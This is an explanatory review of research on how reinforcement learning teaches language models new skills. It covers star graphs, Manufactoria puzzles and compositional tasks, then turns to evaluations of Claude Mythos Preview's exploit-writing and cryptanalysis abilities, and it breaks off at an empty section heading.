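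Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct learned to multiply three-digit or four-digit numbers with more than 90% accuracy within 100 updates when trained on only one of those lengths. When it was trained only on five-digit numbers, its accuracy was still zero after 1,000 updates. Qwen3-4B-Base, a newer and larger model, learned from four, five or six digits alone, and each time it could then also multiply numbers of other lengths, from three to nine digits.

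The researchers then compared mixtures with small and large gaps, drawing the lengths at random throughout training.

| Model | Smaller gaps | Larger gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9 digits | 3, 6 and 9 digits |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 4, 6 and 10 digits | 4, 10 and 18 digits |

With smaller gaps, the models learned the lengths in quick succession and made some progress even on the longest. With larger gaps, accuracy on the second length plateaued for a long time, and accuracy on the longest never rose above zero.

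The smaller model provides the better comparison because both of its mixtures end at nine digits. It did better on nine-digit problems when trained on the mixture with smaller gaps, even though they make up only a seventh of that mixture and a third of the other. It also learned five-digit problems from that mixture, which is good evidence that limited capacity did not cause its failure when it trained on five-digit numbers alone. The larger model's two mixtures end at different lengths, so its failure at 18 digits may be due as much to the length as to the gap.

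### Problems at the edge of competence

Both theories assume that the model starts with some skill, but nobody knows exactly what pretraining has taught an ordinary language model. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, avoided this problem by pretraining their own 100-million-parameter model only on artificial word problems. These problems are about things like the number of animals in a zoo, and take two to ten arithmetic operations to solve. The researchers then trained the model with GRPO on about 200,000 problems from one of four ranges of operation counts.

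| Operations in the training problems | Change in reward during training |
|---|---|
| 7–10 | levels off, too easy |
| 9–12 | rises clearly |
| 11–14 | rises clearly |
| 17–20 | levels off, too hard |

Before reinforcement learning, the model could solve some problems with 11 to 14 operations when given 128 attempts, but almost none with 15 to 20. Zhang and colleagues call the first range the edge of competence. Training on problems in that range raised pass@128 by up to 42 percentage points, and the model also improved on problems with 15 to 20 operations, which it hadn't practiced. They counted a solution as correct only if every step was right, so lucky answers can't explain the gain.

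On problems with ten operations or fewer, reinforcement learning made single attempts more reliable but never raised pass@128, which was already close to its maximum. Zhang and colleagues think this explains a dispute over whether reinforcement learning gives language models new abilities or only makes existing ones more reliable. Researchers tended to find new abilities when they tested unfamiliar problems, but not when they tested problems that pretraining had covered well.

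Ran-Milo and colleagues repeated the experiment with a model of the same design and pretraining. After training on 20-operation problems alone, it solved 43% of such problems within 128 attempts. Training on everything from 10 to 20 operations raised this to 85%, and training on 10 to 17 operations gave 79%. Some of the 43% is probably luck, because they checked only the final answer, and a model with 128 attempts will sometimes guess a small whole number correctly. Whether a problem is easy enough to help depends on the model, and the "easy" problems here had ten operations, the most this model had seen in pretraining.

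*Hard Examples Are All You Need* (Pikus, Tiwari and Ye, 2025) reports that training on the hardest tenth of a set of grade-school mathematics problems raised three models' accuracy by 34 to 39 percentage points, while training on the easiest tenth raised it by only 3 to 15. This is consistent with the account above, because the "hardest" problems were those with the lowest success rates for each model, and the model could still sometimes solve many of them. For Qwen3-4B, 34% of the groups sampled from the hardest tenth contained both successes and failures, compared with 4% from the easiest. That share would be zero for problems in the dead zone.

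Zhang and colleagues also tested how much a model must already know. They pretrained models on problems with up to 20 operations set in one kind of story, and varied how often a second kind appeared, always in problems with only two operations. Reinforcement learning then used both kinds equally, at all levels of difficulty. The models didn't learn to solve the second kind if it made up 0.1% of pretraining or less, but at 1% they learned to solve even problems with 20 operations. Outcome reward could therefore teach the models to combine steps they already knew in a given setting, but not to use those steps in a setting they had hardly seen.

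Rewarding correct steps as well as correct answers still helped at the edge of competence. When Zhang and colleagues did this while training on problems with 11 to 14 operations, single-attempt accuracy on problems with 15 to 20 operations rose by 4% to 5%, a small gain compared with the difference between a model that gets a useful signal and one that gets none.

They also compared reinforcement learning from outcome reward with mid-training on worked solutions, using the same total compute. Spending most of the compute on worked solutions gave the best single-attempt accuracy on problems with 11 to 14 operations. On harder problems, spending most of it on reinforcement learning was better.

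### Easy problems that teach the wrong strategy

A problem can be easy enough for a model to solve and still not help it learn. In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on star graphs with ten branches and ten nodes per path. The model could write out its search but had to end with the whole path. It never succeeded, so its reward was always zero.

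Prakash and Buvanesh first tried ordinary reinforcement learning and three methods designed for sparse rewards. VinePPO scores a reasoning step by sampling new continuations from before and after it and comparing how often they succeed. When all of them fail, every step gets the same score of zero. The second method also scores individual steps, but uses another model to write the continuations. With helper models that could solve 65% or 85% of the hard graphs, about half of the steps received a score that looked useful. The model in training still didn't learn, and its output often decayed into repeated words. Prakash and Buvanesh suspect that the helpers reasoned too differently from it. The third method aims for at least one success among several varied attempts, and its training was unstable.

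None of these methods solved any hard graphs, although all of them worked on small graphs where the model started with a success rate of about 20%. Prakash and Buvanesh had to write their own versions of several methods, so better versions might do more. But the explanation for VinePPO's failure doesn't depend on how the method is implemented, because it compares success rates and therefore needs the model to succeed sometimes.

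Then they left the algorithm alone and changed half of the training problems.

| Easier half of the training problems | Hard graphs learned | What the model did |
|---|---|---|
| 5 branches, paths of 5 nodes | yes | searched successfully |
| 2 branches, paths of 5 nodes | no | explored only two branches, then answered |
| 5 branches, paths of 2 nodes | no | looked up the target next to the start |

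In both failed runs, the training reward settled at about one half because the model solved the easier problems and none of the hard ones. It had learned a strategy that worked only on the easy graphs. With two branches, there is no need to keep searching after the second, and with two-node paths, there is no need to search at all. After training only on the graphs with five branches and five-node paths, the model solved about 65% of the hard graphs, which it had never solved before.

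An easy problem is useful only if it requires the same strategy as the hard one, with fewer steps or choices. In the theory this is always true, because the problems differ only in length. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that real problems can be hard for other reasons, such as requiring rare skills that easy problems don't use, and that their analysis doesn't cover planning or search.

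## Manufactoria puzzles that a language model could not solve before training

With suitable easier problems in its training, a small language model learned to solve star graphs on which it had never succeeded. This kind of gain is relevant to the dispute over whether reinforcement learning gives language models new strategies or only makes them use existing ones more often. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) tested this question with programming puzzles, each of which a model had failed in all 128 attempts.

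### Better with one attempt, worse with hundreds

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) made the skeptical case by comparing open models before and after training with outcome reward. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but with tens or hundreds of attempts the original models caught up and then overtook them. The table shows this for Qwen2.5-7B on olympiad-level mathematics problems that were not in its training set.

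| Training steps | Solved with one attempt | Solved within 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Another trained version of this model solved 19 of the 30 problems in a 2024 mathematics competition when given many attempts. The original model solved those 19 and four more. The original models' success doesn't seem to come from lucky guesses. The researchers read the reasoning behind correct answers to 25 grade-school problems that one original model rarely solved, and found at least one sound solution for 24 of them.

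Yue and colleagues conclude that the original model limits what training on outcome reward can achieve. They found that the original model gave a high probability to the trained model's solutions, though they checked this on only two problems. Fine-tuning on a stronger model's written solutions, by contrast, raised the success rate at every number of attempts. This fine-tuning is step supervision, so it can supply steps that the model would hardly ever have produced itself.

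In *The Invisible Leash?*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) made the comparison question by question, with thousands of attempts. They focused on ProRL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model that Liu, Diao and colleagues had trained by reinforcement learning for unusually long and presented in 2025 as evidence that such training can widen the range of problems a model can solve. Four of ProRL's developers also worked on the new comparison.

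On about 3,400 questions, the later version of ProRL solved 48 that its starting model had not, but failed 175 that the starting model had solved. Even two identical models would differ on some questions, because a rare success can appear in one sample and not in the next, but chance alone would produce about as many gains as losses.

Making correct answers more frequent doesn't by itself explain the losses. Wu and colleagues proved that if training raised the probability of every correct answer to a question in the same proportion, pass@k could not fall for any k. But real training works from a few sampled attempts and changes weights that all questions share. Huang and colleagues found that GRPO gradually suppresses low-probability uses of words such as "wait" and "perhaps", which often begin a new line of reasoning. A model could lose unusual solutions this way.

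The dispute has to be about whether the original model would produce a solution within a practical number of attempts. A language model gives every string of tokens some probability above zero, so with enough attempts it would eventually write any program or proof.

By that standard, ProRL's results are mixed. On puzzles about coloring a graph with 20 nodes, it solved 88% with one attempt, whereas its starting model solved none with one attempt and 90% within 4,096 attempts. On the boxnet puzzles, the starting model solved 35% within 16,384 attempts, compared with ProRL's 49%. Wu and colleagues suggest that ProRL may have become better at combining partly reliable skills, or at writing answers in the format the checker requires.

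### Combining skills the model already has

In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) argued that reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine skills. They first taught a model to apply a set of string functions with meaningless names, such as func_16, one at a time. They then hid the definitions and asked the model to apply one function to the output of another. If one function reversed a string and the other repeated it, the answer for "abc" would be "cbacba".

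Reinforcement learning on single functions didn't teach the model to combine them. When the training also included some problems with two functions, the model learned to handle longer combinations than it had practiced. Fine-tuning on the model's own successful attempts did not have this effect. *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* reports that the original model, given many attempts, nearly caught up with the trained model on problems with one or two functions but stayed well behind on problems with three or more. Like Zhang and colleagues, Yuan and colleagues therefore think that the skeptical results hold only on tasks where the original model already does fairly well.

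The skill also carried over to Countdown, in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target, but only if it had already learned the basic skills for Countdown. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) reports that a model learned some kinds of Countdown expressions sooner than others. It first mastered those that split into two parts of equal size, such as (a + b) × (c + d), and had lasting trouble with some that nest one operation inside another.

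*Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that training on separate skills often improved those skills but did not reliably help with combined tasks, while training on combined tasks improved both. In *Composition-RL* (2026), training on pairs of joined problems raised accuracy on chains of three problems by 10 to 29 percentage points, depending on the model.

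In *Select and Improve* (2026), models had to solve chains of three to five arithmetic problems. Reinforcement learning helped a lot if the model had previously seen two-part worked examples, but not at all if it had seen only single problems. The paper describes this as in tension with the results of Yuan and colleagues, whose model had learned only single functions beforehand.

The difficulty of the training problems may explain part of the disagreement. Yuan and colleagues included problems with only two functions, which a model that knows both can sometimes solve by chance. A chain of three to five problems leaves more room for error, and a model that never completes one gets no reward to learn from. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) provides some support for this. On chains of four string functions, direct reinforcement learning stayed below 3% accuracy. A supervised warm-up on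 combined functions reached about 40%, and reinforcement learning then raised that to about 50%, with half as much total training.

These disputes are hard to settle because nobody knows everything an ordinary language model saw in pretraining. *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* avoids this problem by pretraining a transformer only on chains of simple rules for rewriting symbols. After training with a yes-or-no reward for the final answer, the transformer solved new problems that the pretrained version rarely solved, even with many more attempts.

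### A puzzle game turned into a programming language

Sun and colleagues wanted problems that could not have appeared in a model's pretraining data. They chose Manufactoria, a 2010 Flash game in which the player builds a factory that sorts robots. Each robot carries a strip of colored tape. One kind of machine removes the color at the front of the tape and sends the robot along a path that depends on that color. Another adds a color to the end.

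The original solutions existed only as pictures on old websites. Sun and colleagues invented a small programming language for the game, explained it in the prompt and wrote 14 families of new puzzles. In the family called HAS, the factory must accept a robot if its tape contains a certain sequence anywhere. For the sequence BRRR (a blue followed by three reds), a correct program keeps track of how much of the sequence it has just seen:

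| Matched so far | If the next color is red | If the next color is blue |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | still nothing | B |
| B | BR | B |
| BR | BRR | B |
| BRR | accept the robot | B |

The last column is easy to get wrong. A blue in the wrong place ends one match but may begin another, so the program has to go back to "B". How far it goes back depends on the target sequence. If the target is GGRBB and the program has just read two greens, a third green leaves it where it was, because the last two colors are still GG.

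Before training, Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved none of these puzzles within 128 attempts. In the failed attempt that Sun and colleagues print, the plan was to build a finite-state machine, the standard method and the one in the table. But the program rejected the robot at the first color that didn't fit, so it would have accepted only tapes that begin with BRRR. It also lacked a keyword that the language requires. The model's explanation incorrectly described the program as accepting BBRRR.

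The model therefore had the general idea before reinforcement learning but could not turn it into a working program in an unfamiliar language. This makes the puzzles a less complete test of new strategies than they might seem, although one printed attempt can't show how often the model started from the right plan.

### A score for programs that partly work

Sun and colleagues first trained the model on 742 HAS puzzles, giving a reward of 1 to a program that passed every test and 0 to any other. The model made no progress, as we would expect when GRPO has no successes to compare with the failures.

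They then rewarded the share of tests that a program passed. This is still an outcome signal, but it can give different scores to two programs that both fail. The model's score rose for about 100 steps and then leveled off. Fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its programs passed every test.

A program can pass a high share of the tests without implementing the full strategy. The program that accepts only tapes beginning with BRRR passes every test in which the sequence is missing or comes first. GRPO also gives such programs a lot of credit. Suppose that, in a group of 16, seven programs pass half of the tests, eight pass 90% and one passes them all. The perfect program then gets an advantage of +1.3, and each of the eight nearly correct ones gets +0.8. Together, those eight pull the model toward nearly correct programs about five times as strongly as the perfect program pulls it toward the full solution.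 With the all-or-nothing reward, only the perfect program would have a positive advantage.

Sun and colleagues rewarded the model for the share of tests it passed only as a warm-up, then went back to the all-or-nothing reward. For about 450 steps, the model solved fewer than 1% of its training puzzles. Its success rate then rose sharply and ended near 100% on both training puzzles and new ones.

The network's size and the puzzles stayed the same throughout, so capacity was not the obstacle. Unlike partial solutions and worked examples, the warm-up gave the model no correct steps, only information about which of the model's own programs came closer to working.

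Sun and colleagues saw a similar plateau and jump in a 14-billion-parameter Nemotron model on the same puzzles, and in Qwen3-4B-Instruct on two other tasks. On one of those tasks, the REGEX family of Manufactoria puzzles, performance collapsed when they kept training the model after it had learned the task. They call the jumps grokking, but the flat success rate on the training puzzles fits the parity pattern.

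### What 128 failures can show

Each training step used 48 puzzles with 16 attempts at each, or 768 attempts. A model that succeeds once in 100,000 attempts will solve a puzzle about once every 130 steps and learn nothing from the reward in between.

A test with 128 attempts per puzzle would probably miss a success rate that low. After n failures in a row on one puzzle, the highest success rate that is still compatible with the result, at 95% confidence, is

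1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

For 128 failures, this is 2.3%. If Sun and colleagues ran 128 attempts on each of their 100 test puzzles, all 12,800 attempts failed, which puts an upper limit of about 1 in 4,300 on the average success rate. The table shows how easily such a test could miss a lower rate.

| True average success rate | Chance of no success in 12,800 attempts | Average training steps per success |
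|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 28% | 13 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 88% | 130 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99% | 1,302 |
| 0 | 100% | no success ever |

Wu and colleagues give a real example. On a set of dice puzzles, ProRL's starting model solved none within four attempts, 32% within 128 and all of them within 8,192. Anyone who had stopped at four attempts would have reported a success rate of zero. (Their checker looked only at final answers, so a few of the rare successes may have been luck.)

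We therefore can't conclude from Sun and colleagues' experiment that the original model was unable to write a correct program. Training may have raised its success rate from 1 in 100,000 to nearly 100%, which skeptics could describe as making an existing strategy more frequent. But people who use the model, or judge how dangerous it might become, would go from never seeing it succeed to seeing it succeed almost every time.

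The plateau can be misread in a similar way. The model made about 346,000 attempts over 450 steps. About 35 would have succeeded at a success rate of 1 in 10,000, and more than 1,700 at a rate of 0.5%. Any successes may already have used the method that later became dominant. Sun and colleagues write that the model discovered the key strategy when its success rate jumped, but they print only one attempt from before training and one from after it, with none from the plateau. The success rate may simply have been growing from a very low level until it became visible.

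Training for 1,000 steps took about three days on 16 Nvidia H100 chips, so the plateau lasted more than a day. If the researchers had stopped at step 400, they would have concluded that the method had failed.

### Shortening the plateau

Sun and colleagues tried two ways to help the model learn more from rare successes. In one, *experience replay*, they saved successful attempts and added as many as three of the most recent ones to the group when the same puzzle came up again. Compared with ordinary training, the jump came earlier, but the model then took longer to reach its final level. They suspected the delay arose because an older version of the model had written the saved attempts.

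They also tried giving the model feedback during an attempt. When a program failed, they removed the marker that ends the response, inserted the failed tests and let the model continue. Together with replay, this made the jump happen even earlier, but it also made training less stable. The model often kept its original program even after seeing which tests had failed.

The warm-up also helped on the REGEX family, whose puzzles the model occasionally solved before training. After 100 steps of rewarding the share of tests passed, the model learned faster and more steadily than it did with the all-or-nothing reward from the start.

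### Two curricula of equal difficulty

A curriculum of easier puzzles could replace the warm-up, but only if they were the right kind of puzzles. Sun and colleagues first trained the model on three basic families, which required it to recognize an exact tape, recognize how a tape starts, or add colors to the end of a tape. They then trained one copy of the model on REGEX and another on a family called COMPR, and moved both to HAS.

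| Second stage | Example of a puzzle | Result on HAS |
|---|---|---|
| REGEX | Accept tapes made of one or more RBRs, with an optional B at the end | nearly all solved |
| COMPR | Read blue as 1 and red as 0, and accept numbers of at least 13 | stuck at a low success rate |

The two families each provided about 550 training puzzles and were about equally hard, judging by the average scores of four well-known language models. REGEX puzzles, like HAS puzzles, require the model to follow a pattern through the tape, while COMPR puzzles require it to compare numbers. The lesson is the same as in the star-graph experiment with two branches, where the easier problems rewarded a strategy that did not help on the harder ones.

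The gap in difficulty was about the same for both curricula, so its size can't explain why only one worked. But the comparison seems to rest on a single training run for each, and chance can greatly affect when a jump occurs.

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) describes a method that uses pass@k to find problems near or beyond the limit of what a particular model can solve, adds guidance from a teacher on those problems, and then applies reinforcement learning. This raised both single-attempt accuracy and pass@256 for Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek models, whereas Yue and colleagues had found that ordinary training tends to lower pass@256. But the teacher's guidance can contain correct steps, so the gain doesn't come from outcome reward alone.

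### The family that stayed unsolved

The warm-up failed on a harder family of puzzles called PREPEND, in which the factory has to put a sequence such as BR at the front of the tape. The share of tests passed rose a little and then leveled off, and no program passed all the tests.

The difficulty is that the machines can add colors only to the end of the tape and remove them only from the front. For a tape that contains only red and blue, one solution is to add a yellow marker, then B, then R. The program then moves colors one at a time from the front to the end until the yellow marker reaches the front, and removes it:

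```
original tape                 R R B
add yellow, blue and red      R R B Y B R
move the first three colors   Y B R R R B
remove the yellow marker      B R R R B
```

Sun and colleagues note that whether a warm-up works depends on the difficulty of the puzzles and the model's capacity. Capacity seems the less likely obstacle here, because this solution needs only seven machines, one fewer than the program the trained model wrote for BRRR. But a program that doesn't move the whole tape around has little chance of passing most tests, so the graded reward probably offers few useful steps toward the solution. To check this, researchers could show the model some solutions and see whether it learned to write its own.

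### Bouncing balls, and how far the skill transfers

Sun and colleagues studied transfer with a task already popular as an informal test of language models. The model has to write a Python program that predicts where a ball bouncing inside a polygon will be at a given time. Pretraining data may well contain similar programs, so the task does not test whether a model can learn something unfamiliar.

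Qwen3-4B-Instruct trained on 6,000 basic problems, 1,000 from each of six variants: a rotating container, a moving container, a spinning ball, a ball under gravity, several containers, and several balls. The model could already solve a few of these problems, so it needed no warm-up. With an all-or-nothing reward, its success rate on the training problems stayed near zero for most of the first 200 steps and then jumped to about 70%.

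| Test problems | Success rate after training |
|---|---|
| Same variants, basic level | 70–85% |
| Same variants, easy level (one step harder than in training) | 50–75% |
| Same variants, medium level | 15–50% |
| Same variants, hard level | below 10% |
| Unseen combinations of two variants | 60–70% |
| Special cases with perfectly periodic motion | near zero |

The harder levels have faster balls and tighter containers with more sides, so collisions are more frequent and small errors matter more. The model's skill therefore extends beyond its training problems, but not very far.

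Before training, the model solved almost none of the problems that combined different kinds of motion, such as those in which the container both rotates and moves. Afterward it solved 60% to 70% of them, although it had practiced each kind of motion only separately. In *OMEGA* (2025), an earlier study of mathematics by some of the same researchers, training a model on two skills separately almost never enabled it to use them together.

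Sun and colleagues think programs are easier to combine because a programmer can often join two pieces of code without inventing a new method. A simulation can update the container's angle and position in separate lines, and the collision code then uses both values. A mathematics problem that needs two techniques may also require an insight about how they fit together. This would also explain why Yuan and colleagues' model needed some practice with combinations when Sun and colleagues' didn't, though the two groups used different models and tasks.

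In the periodic cases, the ball bounces back and forth along the same line forever, and the model's score stayed near zero. Sun and colleagues take this as evidence that reinforcement learning did not teach the model to find qualitatively new solutions. But a program that simulates collisions correctly should handle periodic motion without a special case, so the failure may instead mean that the model's programs were less general than we would expect from their scores on ordinary scenes. The periodic tests also used a different prompt format, and in the construction Sun and colleagues describe, the ball bounces between two polygons, one inside the other. Either difference could cause a model trained only on ordinary scenes to fail.

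## Claude Mythos Preview's hacking ability and where it came from

Sun and colleagues' model learned to solve Manufactoria puzzles because they trained it on those puzzles. In April 2026, the AI company Anthropic reported a similarly steep rise in the ability to break into software with Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose language model, and said it had not explicitly trained the model to do this. If so, the model gained this dangerous ability through transfer. Anthropic (2026) at first gave the model only to selected organizations, through a program for defending software called Project Glasswing.

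To attack software, someone has to find a *vulnerability*, a flaw that lets them make a program misbehave, and then write an *exploit*, which uses the flaw to do something the program should prevent. The evidence for a sudden gain in skill is much better for writing exploits than for finding vulnerabilities.

### What the new model could do

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) compares the model with its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6. The table combines figures from that paper with one from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a report on the model's abilities and safety.

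| Test | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Working exploits for known Firefox flaws | 2 in several hundred attempts | 181 |
| Crashes in open-source programs, two mildest of five levels | about 250–275 | 595 |
| Complete control of an open-source program, the most severe level | 0 | 10 |
| Known flaws reproduced from a description (CyberGym) | 67% | 83% |

Mythos Preview's lead over Opus 4.6 is widest on the hardest tasks. Opus 4.6 could already make programs crash, but it could hardly ever use a crash to take control of the program. Carlini and colleagues also report that Mythos Preview found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser when users told it to. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked for an exploit in the evening and had a working one by morning.

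The 181 Firefox exploits reflect the model's reliability more than the number of different flaws it could use. The system card describes a test with 250 attempts, run without some of the browser's usual defenses. If the exploits came from a test of that size, the model succeeded about 72% of the time. But nearly every success relied on the same two flaws. When Anthropic removed those two, Mythos Preview still did better than earlier models. It could use four different flaws to take control, while Opus 4.6 could use only one, unreliably.

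Academic researchers confirmed the gain in May with new benchmarks. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports results on ExploitGym, a set of 898 flaws that developers have since fixed. Given two hours per flaw, Mythos Preview exploited 157 in the intended way, compared with 15 for Opus 4.6.

### The case for transfer

Carlini and colleagues write that they did not explicitly train the model to have these abilities, which "emerged as a downstream consequence of general improvements in code, reasoning, and autonomy". They add that the same improvements make a model better at both repairing and exploiting vulnerabilities.

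This is plausible because, according to Carlini and colleagues, writing an exploit is mostly a mechanical process of combining well-understood techniques, even when the flaw and the combination are new. In the smaller experiments by Yuan and colleagues and by Sun and colleagues, reinforcement learning taught models to combine skills they already had. A model that gets better at long programming tasks might likewise get better at combining attack techniques.

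Mythos Preview also improved at tasks other than hacking, as we would expect if general gains were the cause. For the system card, Anthropic combined hundreds of benchmarks into a single score and found that its models had recently improved 1.86 to 4.3 times as fast as before, depending on where the researchers divided the timeline. The estimate is rough because few benchmarks are hard enough to measure Mythos Preview well. Anthropic attributes the gains it can identify to advances by its human researchers but has not published the details.

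Hacking ability also seems to grow at about the same speed as programming ability. METR, a research non-profit, measures the length of software tasks that models can complete, based on how long the tasks take people. Its results imply that this length has doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports a similar doubling time for hacking tasks. We would expect this if hacking ability came from programming ability, but it could also happen if companies trained their models in both.

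OpenAI's GPT-5.5 performed about as well as Mythos Preview on some tests. It solved 71.4% of AISI's expert-level tasks, compared with 68.6% for Mythos Preview, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* notes that this difference is within the margin of error. Mythos Preview's hacking ability therefore probably doesn't come from something unique to Anthropic's training, although both companies may have trained on security tasks.

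### Security material in the training data

Anthropic's statement doesn't rule out that the model practiced tasks related to hacking. A model trained to repair vulnerabilities, for example, would learn a good deal about how they work, even if nobody rewarded it for an exploit. The system card's section on training data mentions public web pages, public and private datasets, and text generated by other models, but it doesn't list the tasks used in reinforcement learning.

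The rarity of successes doesn't rule out direct training either. Opus 4.6 succeeded on Firefox in roughly 1 in 200 attempts. At that rate, about one in 13 groups of 16 attempts would contain a success, which could be enough for outcome reward to work.

The model had certainly seen some security material. When Carlini and colleagues asked it to exploit known flaws in the Linux operating system, it referred to published walkthroughs in a few cases. A walkthrough explains the intermediate steps, so it works much like step supervision. Pretraining on such texts could have taught the model techniques it would have been very unlikely to discover from outcome reward.

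To exclude memorized answers, Carlini and colleagues concentrated on flaws that nobody had reported before. For the same reason, Cheng and colleagues tested models on 12 smart contracts (programs that hold and transfer cryptocurrency) that attackers had exploited after the models' training data ended. In a simulation, Mythos Preview was the only model that succeeded on all 12.

An example from ExploitBench, a second academic benchmark, also counts against memorization. Published exploits for one flaw worked only some of the time, but Mythos Preview wrote one that worked almost every time. Its exploit used a plan that one of the benchmark's creators had privately considered and dismissed as too complex, and no public description of that plan existed.

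These results show that the model didn't just copy solutions, but it may still have learned the underlying techniques from published ones. But exposure alone doesn't easily explain the difference between the two models, because Opus 4.6 had presumably seen much of the same public material and still almost always failed. Exposure could be the main cause only if Anthropic had added a lot of security material between the two models or made much better use of what it had.

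### Steady growth and tests that count only complete success

A skill can also improve gradually but seem to appear suddenly if the tests count only complete success. Multi-step exercises help check for this because they also record partial progress. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, models attacked a simulated company network in a 32-step exercise that would take a human expert about 20 hours.

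| Model | Average steps completed | Completed all 32 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 16 | 0 of 10 attempts |
| Mythos Preview | 22 | 3 of 10 attempts |

Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the exercise, but its average was only six steps higher. Earlier models had also improved. With a tenth of the computing budget, the average rose from 1.7 steps for GPT-4o, released in August 2024, to 9.8 for Opus 4.6.

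A small improvement in the success rate at each step can produce a first complete success. Suppose every step is equally hard and an attempt ends at the first failure. An average of 16 completed steps then implies a success rate of 95.3% per step, and an average of 22 implies 97.6%. The failure rate per step falls by half, and the chance of finishing all 32 steps rises from 22% to 46%. Both models finished less often than these estimates, perhaps by chance or because the later steps are harder.

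AISI cautions that its simulated networks have no active defenders and that models face no penalty for actions that would set off alarms, so the exercise can't show whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system. In the first evaluation, the model failed a second exercise, which simulates an attack on an industrial control system. AISI later reported that a newer version of the model completed this exercise in 3 of 10 attempts and the 32-step one in 6 of 10. A model's measured ability can therefore rise substantially without a new model release.

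ExploitBench also records partial progress. It uses 41 flaws in the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and it checks for 16 separate abilities on the way to full control. Every model tested could trigger the flaws, but only Opus 4.6 and later models got any further. Mythos Preview gained full control with 21 of the 41 flaws, and no other model did so even once under the standard conditions. Opus 4.6's partial progress shows that the ability did not appear all at once. But this progress couldn't have given much warning, because Opus 4.6 came out only two months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and ExploitBench appeared after both.

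Steady growth explains only part of the rise, though. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about 15 security benchmarks, most of which test exploit writing, and fitted a straight line to the scores since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of that line, with a 90% confidence interval of three to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some people saw no difference between the two models, which Epoch AI attributes to tests that used an earlier, weaker version of Mythos Preview or were too easy to separate the models.

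Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Mythos #3*, argues that Claude Mythos Preview was on trend, given the time that had passed and the model's larger size. He thinks the change was that Anthropic could now usefully train larger models, and that the result crossed a threshold at which hacking ability became frightening. That would fit a score above the trend line, because a line drawn against time doesn't account for size. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* also describes a longer rise, with sophisticated abilities throughout 2025 and a notable jump with Opus 4.6.

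The smart-contract results also show that growth sped up before Mythos Preview. Cheng and colleagues measured how much money each model could take in simulation. The amount doubled every 1.1 months for models before Opus 4.5 and has doubled every 0.7 months since then. With only 12 contracts, however, one or two large sums can dominate the total.

It isn't clear that the model's ability to find vulnerabilities rose sharply. Epoch AI found that the number of serious flaws recorded by 21 organizations was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Project Glasswing included up to $100 million in credits for using the model, so people were also searching much harder. In curl, a widely used program that other AI tools had already checked, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concludes that earlier models were already very good at finding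 flaws, and that Mythos Preview's advantage was more in raising fewer false alarms and judging which flaws were serious.

Later models have kept improving, but unevenly. Epoch AI describes Mythos 5, from June, as only modestly better than Mythos Preview. Its successor, Mythos 5.1, matched or exceeded it in Anthropic's own security tests. The gain between two OpenAI models was larger. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of 226 security challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026), OpenAI said Astra had reached its "critical" threshold for cybersecurity.

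### Weaknesses in cryptography

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) also describes improved attacks, found with Mythos Preview, on a proposed digital signature scheme and on a deliberately weakened version of AES, a standard encryption method. Neither attack affects systems in use. Anthropic's researchers say that language models could not break even the most basic ciphers a year earlier.

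The AES result depended on *elicitation*, which means using prompts, tools or further training to find out the most a model can do. At first, the model wrote that there was nothing to find. A researcher told it that models tend to give up on such problems because they assume the problems are impossible, and then sent a few more messages urging it to look for something new. The model found the key idea after about three more days of work. Without those messages, the researchers might have concluded that it lacked the ability. An ability can therefore be first observed long after training produced it.

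The July report includes the prompts and some of the model's reasoning but does not explain how training gave the model this skill. It presents the results as an application of the model's research-level mathematical ability. This is another claim of transfer that no experiment in the report tests.

The weaknesses disclosed in December 2026 come with even less explanation. Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that their researchers had separately found flaws in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The flaws are unrelated to Anthropic's recent papers on lattice cryptography. *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the chief technical officer of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, who called the discovery new and valid. But the companies withheld their methods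 and the exact dates, and did not say how they had trained the models. The disclosure is therefore strong evidence that the ability exists, but it gives little indication of what caused it.

### What an outsider would need to see

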